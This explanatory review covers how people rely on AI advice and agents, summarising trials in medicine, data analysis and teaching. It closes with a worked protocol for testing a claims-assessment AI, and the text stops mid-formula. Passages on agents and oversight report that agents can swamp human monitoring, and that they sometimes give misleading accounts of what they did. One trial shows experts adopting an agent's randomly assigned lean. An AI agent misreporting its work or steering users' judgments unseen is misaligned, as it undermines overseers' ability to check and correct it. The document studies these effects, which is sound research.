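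*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reported the same two errors that Skitka's team found in simulated flights. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. As in the flights, the aid also helped, since correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Neither interruptions nor more complex prescriptions affected the errors that the software caused. This seems to conflict with the flight experiments, but students in those had to keep steering with a joystick the whole time, whereas an interrupted person can return to the task afterwards.

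*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

Whether training helps is less clear. Explaining typical errors helped the students in the flight simulator, but according to the prescribing study, the remedies tested so far, including those that encourage checking, have had little success.

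The four trials of mammograms, heart sounds, tissue images and fetal traces did not test several other findings from cockpit research. None gave clinicians a second task to do at the same time, had two people share responsibility for a reading, or tested a single failure after hundreds of correct outputs. Live ultrasound scanning would be a good setting for testing the effect of a second task, because the operator has to steer the probe while watching the screen. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions while they scan.

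## What changes when the AI writes, argues or does the analysis?

A classifier gives a mark, a category or a number. A language model can give a diagnosis with a page of reasons, and an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can produce a whole statistical analysis. The person who receives this output has far more to check, and there may be no single right answer to check it against.

A language model's overall reliability is also harder to judge. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, point out that a classifier does one narrow job, so its developers can measure how many sick patients it catches and how many healthy ones it clears. A language model will answer almost any question, and its accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. Toma and Yusupov describe a test by Hong and colleagues in which five leading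 models read the same type of brain scan. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for bleeding, which needs fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain.

An AI's reasons for its answer could make the answer either easier or harder to check. A radiologist who sees a chain of reasoning can compare each step with the image, which isn't possible when the AI gives only a category. But a well-written argument for a wrong diagnosis may be more convincing than the diagnosis alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

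### Physicians with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. The physicians' small gain looks like underreliance, although some of them may not have asked the model the right questions.

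Later results are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) summarises a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient-care tasks. It also summarises newer evidence that the gain may depend on training physicians to use AI or on designing the work around it.

Their own experiment used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played patients from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

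The right diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first diagnosis was also right more often with the assistant (57% compared with 47.8%), but chance could explain that difference. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

This looks much better than the 2024 result, but the control group had less help. Goh's physicians without GPT-4 could still use conventional reference sources, whereas the Spanish doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up. The Spanish trial therefore can't show whether the assistant is better than an ordinary reference site. The authors' affiliations also include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

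Cusacovich and colleagues measured overreliance against a baseline. The software also generated suggestions during the unassisted consultations but didn't display them, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. The difference of 17 percentage points, not the full 55.8%, estimates how often the assistant misled doctors in these cases. With so few consultations, the true effect could be anything from zero to very large.

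The high rate of matching errors without any advice may arise partly because the assistant's only input is the conversation, which the doctor steers. A second opinion based on the doctor's own questions is less independent than it appears. If a doctor never asks a breathless patient about a recent long flight, neither the doctor nor the software has the information that would suggest a blood clot in the lung.

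### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared ways of presenting AI advice. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans, typing their answers as free text. One group worked alone. A second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

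| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first in the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right even though its diagnosis was wrong.)

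Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was too large for chance to explain easily. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice don't support this very well, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation.

Part of the gain may have come simply from GPT-4 being more accurate when it had to write out its reasoning. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 in the short format, and the first item on its list was right in 13. A radiologist who always copied GPT-4's answer would score five percentage points higher for each extra case it got right, and the reasoning group was only 7.2 points ahead of the short-format group. An analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured the reasoning format. But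 the format's advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They fairly object that this comparison removes the cases where the model's help mattered most, but the benefit of the reasoning itself remains uncertain.

With the ranked list, radiologists mostly went along with the first item when it was wrong, although the right diagnosis was lower down the list in three of those seven cases. This result is more striking because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and Spitzer and colleagues expected that the model's list might have the same effect. Perhaps a ranked list gives the impression that somebody has already weighed the alternatives. Or these may have been the hardest cases, in which many radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, as the Spanish doctors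 often did. The published rates of following wrong advice don't include a baseline for unaided mistakes.

### An agent that takes sides at random

People may delegate much more than a diagnosis to an agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In October 2026, researchers at the company and its fellowship programme published a trial that tested this assumption.

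In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to advise a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. The specialists had data on the farms and a coding agent, Claude Code, and had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

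The analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists from the published design:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms' results directly, with adjustments for other differences, or compare how much their results changed over time
- assess the effect for all members or only for farms that had enrolled
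- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

The final recommendation was a fifth choice. For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

This design solves a problem that the other trials in this section did not have. When both options are reasonable, neither is wrong advice, so researchers can't count overreliance. Counting agreement doesn't help either, because an analyst and an agent may both prefer yield per hectare for the same good reason. The design instead uses a coin flip to decide which option the agent favours, so analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare start with the same opinions, on average, as analysts whose agent favours the alternative. If the two groups then choose differently, the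 agent's lean caused the difference.

Suppose that 92% of analysts choose option A when the agent favours A, and 20% still choose A when it favours B. The lean then has an effect of 92 − 20 = 72 percentage points. The first group followed the agent 92% of the time and the second 80%, so with groups of equal size the average is 86%. In general,

share who follow the lean = 50% + half the effect of the lean

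The 92 and 20 are invented, but the totals match the trial. Participants' decisions matched the agent's lean on 86% of the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it, and the estimated effect was 72 points. The 72 is the better measure of influence because the 86% includes choices that people would have made anyway. If nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, its lean determined about 72% of the choices.

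Participants who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent opposed their choice than if it agreed. 凤凰网 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial with 50 people could miss small or moderate differences of this kind.

### How the choices reached the recommendation

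The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a much weaker effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent could still have influenced the recommendation, the decision that mattered to the cooperative, through the four earlier choices. The estimated gain depended on those choices, and the recommendation depended on whether that gain was large enough. In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

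An organisation that asks an expert to approve only the final recommendation may therefore be consulting the expert too late. By then, the choice of what to measure has determined much of the answer, and the recommendation follows sensibly from the resulting figures.

The participants remembered most of what they had chosen. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

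These accounts are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may seem. Someone asked why they weighted farms equally will normally give a statistical reason, wherever they first heard it, and may by then sincerely agree with it. It also isn't clearly wrong to feel ownership of a recommendation when the agent had little direct influence on it. The practical problem is that readers of the report see a specialist's name and good reasons, and can't tell that a different coin flip would probably have produced different reasons. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

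### Is it a mistake to defer?

The experimenters had chosen options that a competent analyst could defend, so following the agent was not in itself an error in this trial. Deferring may even have been sensible, since 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An analyst who sees that the agent's work is sound, and has no strong view on how to weight farms, loses little by accepting its suggestion.

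The danger arises when many people do the same. In the trial, the coin varied the lean from one participant to the next, but an ordinary model is likely to lean in similar ways whoever uses it. If a hundred teams study a policy with the same model, and each accepts its suggestion of what to measure, their agreement will look like a hundred independent judgements but contain much less information. The researchers also worry about AI safety research, where people might let a model's lean decide how they test models.

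Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the agent persuaded participants or whether participants just went along with it. They had also registered a prediction that people would recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate more often if the agent favoured that policy. The effect they found, 23 percentage points, could again be chance. The farms were fictional, so nobody would suffer from a poor recommendation, and participants had less reason to resist than an analyst whose reputation depends on the result. The experimenters also made the agent argue for one side, so the trial shows how far experts follow such an agent, but not how often or how strongly agents favour one side in ordinary use.

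The researchers suggest that an agent could present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner would put a standing instruction in the agent's settings telling it to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These ideas are reasonable but uncertain. Many participants gave up a position they had already taken, so asking for their view first may achieve little. Arguments for both sides might work better if the agent doesn't rank them, given how the radiologists treated the first item on GPT-4's list.

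### Handing over more of the work

In the cooperative trial, neither option in any of the four choices was a mistake, so the specialists had no error by the agent to catch there. Expertise seems to help more when an agent can produce invalid work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying skill in data science used the same agent on a hiring test from a major US company while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

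A manager who counted completed work would have preferred the people who delegated most. But the participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions. Weaker analysts may both delegate more and make more mistakes.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 software developers, which gives firmer evidence about what people learn. Developers who had AI help understood the work less well afterwards, except those who used the AI for explanations rather than having it do the work. If the developers chose how to use the AI, that exception may partly reflect who asks for explanations, since a curious developer might have learned more anyway.

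### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They reason that developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can test an agent in advance for everything it might do, and someone has to supervise it while it works. The supervisor must know the field well enough to recognise a bad step, and must keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done.

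Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make effective oversight close to impossible. Agents produce plans, reasoning, drafts and commands to other software faster than anyone can read them. They also ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. The overseer is usually also the user, who has their own work to finish, and the agent does the tasks that would have kept that person's skills in practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could affect training and reinforce behaviour that a better overseer would have stopped.

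Some of this argument rests on observations of people using today's systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations with Claude and found some in which users' beliefs or actions became less in line with reality, although users rated them favourably. Such observations show that these problems occur, but not how much the AI adds to them. The cooperative trial gives randomised evidence that experts adopt an agent's positions, but only within a single piece of work.

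The central claim, that long use erodes skills experts already have, depends much more on research into older automation. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's argument and on later research about operators who lose track of an automated process. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the same dilemma and attributes it to reduced practice and missing feedback as well as automation bias. The trial with 52 developers doesn't test this claim, because it measured how well people formed new skills rather than how well they kept old ones. It is plausible that findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to AI agents, but the evidence from those settings was mixed. The nuclear crews and railway signallers coped better with high degrees of automation than the theory predicted.

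An operator cannot ask a pressure controller why it closed a valve, but a developer can ask an agent to explain its code. This is another difference between agents and autopilots, and it might make the comparison too gloomy. The developers who used AI this way were the ones whose understanding did not suffer. Mitchell and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did and why, so a user who learns from such an account may become confident in a false explanation.

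They recommend that developers build in deliberate pauses that make the user think, and displays that help the user follow what the agent is doing. They also recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills in the field. Most of this follows from human-factors research. But physicians in the heart-sound trial had such a pause, because they had to make their own judgement first, and it did not protect them from a failing AI.

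## Which people, cases and AI errors should a trial use?

Judging first might have worked better in the heart-sound trial if the AI had made only one mistake in forty, or if the participants had been heart specialists. Researchers have to make these choices before a trial starts, and each one affects what the trial can show.

### What to compare

The AI-alone condition takes almost no extra work, because researchers can run the AI on the trial's cases and score its answers. The human-alone condition takes up participants' time, and some trials leave it out, including the mammogram and used-car trials.

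Where people already use a simpler tool, comparing AI with that tool may be more useful than comparing it with no help. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. They presented the signal to some physicians, chosen at random, as an AI's prediction, and to the rest as the result of an ordinary dipstick test. Both were equally accurate, so any difference in how far physicians changed their minds comes from how they regard the two tools.

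Researchers also have to decide whether each person works in one condition or several. People differ a great deal in skill, and if everyone works both with and without the AI, those differences largely cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. But the first session can affect the second. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and they made almost no mistakes except on the one kind of image that the AI systematically got wrong. Those who started with the AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it.

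The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with the AI and half without it. This spreads the benefit of practice evenly, but it can't cancel an effect that runs in only one direction. People who start with the AI can carry its errors into their unaided work, while people who start unaided have none to carry. A break of some weeks dulls the memory of particular cases, though it may do less about a habit. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on academic advising, avoided the problem by giving each person only one condition, since people adjust their trust to what they have just seen. That takes more participants. (To follow behaviour over months, an organisation can instead introduce the aid in different offices at different dates.)

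### Novices, trainees or working experts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs to know how new control rooms affect operators, but it can rarely get enough operators for an experiment. Its Human Performance Test Facility therefore collects data from students and former operators. Under a principle called "equal but different", researchers simplify the work until students find it about as demanding as operators find the real work. They cut the number of controls on the panels by 43% and chose steps that need no diagnosis, such as checking the state of a valve, watching a gauge for a change, or opening and closing a control.

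*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall workload ratings or in heart and brain measurements. However, the operators rated a few specific kinds of demand lower, and with only 18 of them, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers can train novices to serve as models of experts.

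That conclusion is too strong for trials of decision aids, because the comparison did not cover how well people caught the automation's errors. Two people can find a task equally tiring and still differ in whether they recognise a wrong instruction. In the mammogram trial, beginners did almost as well as experts when the advice was right, but less than half as well when it was wrong.

Students are more useful for finding problems that don't depend on expertise. *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025) found that both students and operators had to make repeated attempts to work the touchscreen, especially near its top and bottom edges. Both groups also rated their workload lower than the physiological measurements suggested, so relying on ratings alone would have misled a researcher studying either group. The programme is still running, and *Human Performance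 Test Facility Volume 7* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) compares touchscreens with conventional panels.

In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) ran controlled experiments on simple tasks with lay people, and more open-ended studies with experts, including airline pilots, of how an AI could fit into their decisions. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but an organisation that wants to know how many errors its own staff will catch has to test its own staff, including the newest of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly warns that studies of online crowd workers show only how people in general decide with an AI.

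### Choosing the cases

Even a case with a known outcome may have no right answer. Zhang points out that two loan applicants with identical profiles can have different outcomes, with one defaulting and the other repaying, so an officer who approves both has made no avoidable mistake. Zhang therefore used tasks whose answers did not depend on chance.

Dropping every case on which the experts disagree is the easiest way to get clear answers, but it also removes the hardest cases. In Zhang's experiments, people relied on wrong advice especially when the decision was difficult, so a trial of easy cases would probably make people look better at rejecting wrong advice than they are. It is better to keep a hard case if the experts can agree on an answer after discussing it.

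Real cases usually come with information that the AI does not receive, and leaving it out can change the result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient's circumstances that the AI did not have, or both. On average, the extra information improved their performance but the predictions did not. Researchers who remove such information to tidy the cases take away the main thing the person can add. Invented cases have the same weakness unless researchers invent the background too, but they make it easy to change one detail while keeping the rest the same.

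Researchers also choose how often the problem appears. If one claim in 100 is fraudulent, a participant who judges 80 claims may never see a fraudulent one. Raising the share to one in five gives enough cases to measure, but people may look harder when they find fraud often. Overall accuracy also no longer describes performance on the normal workload, as in the fetal-trace trial.

### Errors on purpose

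Researchers can wait for a working AI to make mistakes, as the pathology trial did, or simulate the AI by deciding in advance what it will display. About a third of the studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used simulation. The survey of experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes a third method, setting tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Simulation gives the most control, but invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the real AI on many old cases and showing participants the mistakes it makes.

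A trial with more AI errors shows more about how each participant handles them. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through 30 problems with an AI that was right either 71% or 64% of the time, so each saw roughly nine to eleven errors. But participants notice errors this frequent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched a tool draw diagrams from written requests and were randomly assigned to see it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They then stated how much they would pay to use it, under rules that made an honest answer the most profitable one. People who had seen more failures offered less.

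What people would pay shows that they learn to distrust an aid with a high error rate, though it doesn't measure how carefully they check. The 30% of planted errors in the mammogram trial may have had the same effect on trust.

A lower error rate also has a drawback, because it can leave some types of error untested. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 45 students work through emergency procedures with automation that was wrong on two of 25 steps. Both errors were in steps where the student checked the state of a control. Only four steps involved operating a control, too few to include an error, so the experiment can't show what students do when the automation indicates the wrong control to operate.

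The timing of the first error also matters. An error in the first few cases makes people wary of the aid for the rest of the session, while a late one, as in the mammogram trial, tests them after they have come to trust it. Researchers should vary the position of the first error from person to person, because if it always falls on the same case, they can't separate the effect of its timing from that of the case's difficulty.

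### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

Asking participants for their own answer first makes the AI's influence easy to measure. *Adjust for Trust* looked only at problems where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and counted how often the participant switched. When the two answers already match, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI.

But the extra question can change how people decide. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which clinicians interpreted knee scans, electrocardiograms, spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. Two of the studies tested both orders.

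| Share of right answers | Clinician alone | AI alone | Own answer first, then advice | Advice first | Second clinician settles disagreements (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| Electrocardiograms | 54% | 70% | 66% | 82% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | not tested | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos | 77% | 82% | 80% | not tested | 85% |

(The paper also gives the endoscopy AI's accuracy as 80% and as 84%.)

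Clinicians who saw the advice first did better in both comparisons. In the knee-scan comparison, each of 14 radiologists saw the advice first for 120 scans and answered before seeing it for another 120. When they answered first, they gained only one percentage point from the advice, perhaps because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. Some of the difference could come from the scans themselves if the two sets were not equally difficult.

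The electrocardiogram study randomly assigned 44 people either to see the AI's advice first or to answer unaided first, and its result is harder to believe. Those who saw the advice first were right 82% of the time with an AI that was right 70% of the time, so they corrected at least two-fifths of its errors. Yet clinicians in the other group were right only 54% of the time unaided. The advice-first group may have been more skilled, but nobody can check because its members never gave an unaided answer.

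Nobody actually worked in the way that the last column describes. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it from the recorded first answers. If the AI agreed with one clinician, that answer stood. If not, a second clinician's answer decided the case. With radiologists who are right 76% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the final answer is right when

- the first radiologist and the AI are both right: 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.608
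- only the AI is right, and the second radiologist agrees with it: 0.24 × 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.146
- only the first radiologist is right, and the second agrees: 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.76 = 0.116

These add up to 87%, which matches the simulation. The calculation assumes that all three make unrelated errors. It also explains the poor result with electrocardiograms, where the second opinion was barely better than chance. In a real department, second readers would soon realise that they were seeing only disputed cases, and might read them differently. The simulation is a quick way to find an arrangement worth testing, but the arrangement still has to be tested.

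For most trials, the best order is the one the organisation intends to use. If the researchers also need unaided answers, they can collect them in a separate session.

### What participants are told

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct the same mistake differently when they think an AI made it. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own marks.

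When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects and counties, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference. A trial whose planted errors all go in one direction can therefore miss an effect or make it seem more general than it is.

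The larger problem, under both labels, was that the average teacher's mark was still about 1.5 points off, even with the checklist in plain view. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have been three points off. No teacher marked the exercise without seeing a 5, so we can't tell how much of the error the wrong mark caused.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they credited it with more ability. This is doubtful, because teachers in both versions rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, and they gave those ratings after choosing their marks. But the effect of the label is well supported, because the label was assigned at random and each teacher saw only one exercise, so earlier errors could not have influenced anyone. This design needed 1,339 teachers to produce 1,339 decisions.

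A warning about AI errors can also affect how many participants report noticing them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Researchers should therefore tell participants what the eventual users will be told. The nuclear students were told that their automation was highly reliable but not perfect, which is about what an honest supplier would tell users.

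### Pay, pressure and honesty

Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and the nuclear students earned course credit by the hour. Neither reward depended on accuracy. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to check, but it may make them more careful than they are at work, where speed also counts. A trial's rewards should be as close as possible to those of the job.

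Participants also drop out of long trials. The endoscopy study asked clinicians to diagnose up to 90 short videos. Of the 256 who diagnosed at least one, only 128 got through 60 and 95 finished. Those who stay may be more conscientious than those who leave. Paid working time and a shorter list of cases would both reduce dropout.

If the job involves interruptions or deadlines, the trial should include them, because complacency in the flight experiments appeared mainly when people had several things to do. The students in the nuclear study had to watch twelve gauges throughout each procedure and tap a label whenever one fell below 20%. Their reaction times measured how much attention the main task left free. An office trial could use routine emails instead. Participants need to have the extra work in every condition, or it will distort the comparison.

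Planted errors deceive people, so researchers have to explain them afterwards. This is particularly important with professionals, who might otherwise apply a false rule at work. The participants who sorted images of cells, for example, repeated the AI's mistakes when they later answered without its help. A good debriefing identifies each wrong recommendation and gives the right answer. If the participants share an office, the researchers may have to wait until everyone has finished before debriefing anyone, because people who have been debriefed could tell the others about the errors.

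Before collecting any data, researchers should also publish a dated plan that names the outcomes they will compare. Suppose an aid has no effect and a researcher tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Goulas and colleagues registered a later trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), whose main outcomes include how often teachers accept or override the AI's mark and whether this depends on the mark being right. Researchers can still report unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned. Dickerson and Hughes Green did so with their analysis of the touchscreen edges, and called for further research because they had not planned it.

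### A worked protocol

Suppose a benefits agency wants to give its claims officers an AI that reads each file and recommends paying or refusing the claim. The AI was right on 95% of old claims. The agency wants to know whether officers make better decisions with it, and especially whether they will refuse valid claims because the AI recommended refusal.

The researchers pick 48 officers at random from the staff list, half of them with less than two years' experience. Asking for volunteers would be easier but would attract people who already like the idea. The researchers then divide the officers at random into four groups of 12, each with six new and six experienced officers. Every officer decides two sets of 40 claims, four weeks apart.

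| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without the AI | Set B with the AI |
| 2 | Set B without the AI | Set A with the AI |
| 3 | Set A with the AI | Set B without the AI |
| 4 | Set B with the AI | Set A without the AI |

Twenty-four officers decide each claim with the AI and another 24 decide it without the AI. No officer sees the same claim twice. The researchers also score the AI alone on all 80 claims.

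The trial uses real claims that the agency closed last year, with names removed. Each file includes the letters and telephone notes that officers normally see but the AI does not. Three senior adjudicators, who see neither the original decision nor the AI's recommendation, agree on the right answer. They drop claims where the rules allow either decision, but keep the difficult ones. In each set, 12 of the 40 claims should be refused, the same share as in the agency's ordinary work.

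Four recommendations in each set are wrong. This 10% error rate is twice the AI's normal rate. The AI really made all these mistakes on old claims.

| | A document in the file contradicts the AI | The officer has to work out the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends refusing a valid claim | 1 | 1 |
| AI recommends paying an invalid claim | 1 | 1 |

The first eight recommendations are right. After that, each run of eight claims includes one error at a random position, and the order of the four error types varies between officers. This produces 192 cases in which an officer receives wrong advice, and 192 unaided decisions on the same claims for comparison.

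The recommendation appears as soon as the officer opens the file, because that is how the agency plans to use the AI. Officers receive the training that all staff would get, including the statement that the AI is usually right but can be wrong. The consent form says that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. Officers work in paid time, with their usual hourly target and occasional routine emails in both sessions, and their managers never see individual results. After the last officer finishes, everyone gets a list of the planted errors with the correct decisions.

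The registered plan has two main outcomes. The first is the difference in the share of right decisions with and without the AI. The second is how many valid claims officers refuse when the AI wrongly recommends refusal, compared with officers who decide the same claims unaided. The plan also includes a comparison using only the first sessions, in case starting with the AI affects officers' later unaided decisions.

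The trial stops when 48 officers have completed both sessions or after 12 weeks, whichever comes first, and the researchers don't compare the conditions before then. If they compared them after each fifth of the data and stopped at the first significant difference, an aid with no effect would appear to have one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. They have no pressing reason to look early, because the claims are closed and no claimant can lose money. They stop the trial early only for a practical failure, such as software attaching recommendations to the wrong files or officers finding out which errors are planted.

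The agency also commits in advance not to introduce the AI in the form tested if officers with it refuse more valid claims than officers without it, even after an adjustment for the doubled error rate. Whether 48 officers are enough to detect such a difference depends on how much the officers vary and how small a difference the agency cares about.

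## How is the result scored, and how large must the trial be?

Suppose the benefits agency has run its trial. Its 48 officers each decided 40 claims with the AI and 40 without it, giving 1,920 decisions in each condition. The results below are invented but follow the protocol, so 30% of the claims are invalid and the AI is wrong about 10% of all claims.

| | Officers alone | AI alone | Officers with AI |
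|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims refused (sensitivity) | 75.0% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Valid claims paid (specificity) | 87.5% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| All decisions right (accuracy) | 83.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| d′ (explained below) | 1.82 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| Right when the AI is right | 86.1% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Right when the AI is wrong | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Median time per claim | 6.0 min | – | 4.5 min |

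Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that people catch, and specificity is the share of sound cases that they clear. Accuracy combines the two, so it depends on how common the problem is. If only 5% of claims were invalid, an officer who paid every claim would be 95% accurate without catching any of the invalid ones.

For officers with the AI, the two rows below d′ show the share of right advice they accepted and the share of wrong advice they rejected. The same rows for officers alone provide a baseline. On the 192 claims where the AI was wrong, unaided officers got 120 right and officers who saw its advice got 72 right. Wrong advice therefore led to 48 fewer correct decisions, while right advice led to 156 more.

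These two rows also let the agency correct for the high share of planted errors. In ordinary work the AI is wrong 5% of the time, so officers using it would have an accuracy of 0.95 × 95.1% + 0.05 × 37.5%, or 92.3%. Officers alone score 84.9%, and the AI alone would score 95%. This assumes that officers treat the AI's advice the same way when its errors are rarer.

Decision time is hard to interpret without accuracy, because officers who stop checking the advice also get faster. It is more useful to compare the time officers spend on right and wrong advice. If they accept wrong advice as quickly as right advice, they probably didn't notice anything odd.

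### Discrimination and willingness to say yes

An officer can refuse more invalid claims in two ways, by getting better at recognising them or by refusing more claims of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these. It assumes that each claim gives the officer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the officer refuses the claim if the impression is strong enough. Invalid claims look more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

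d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

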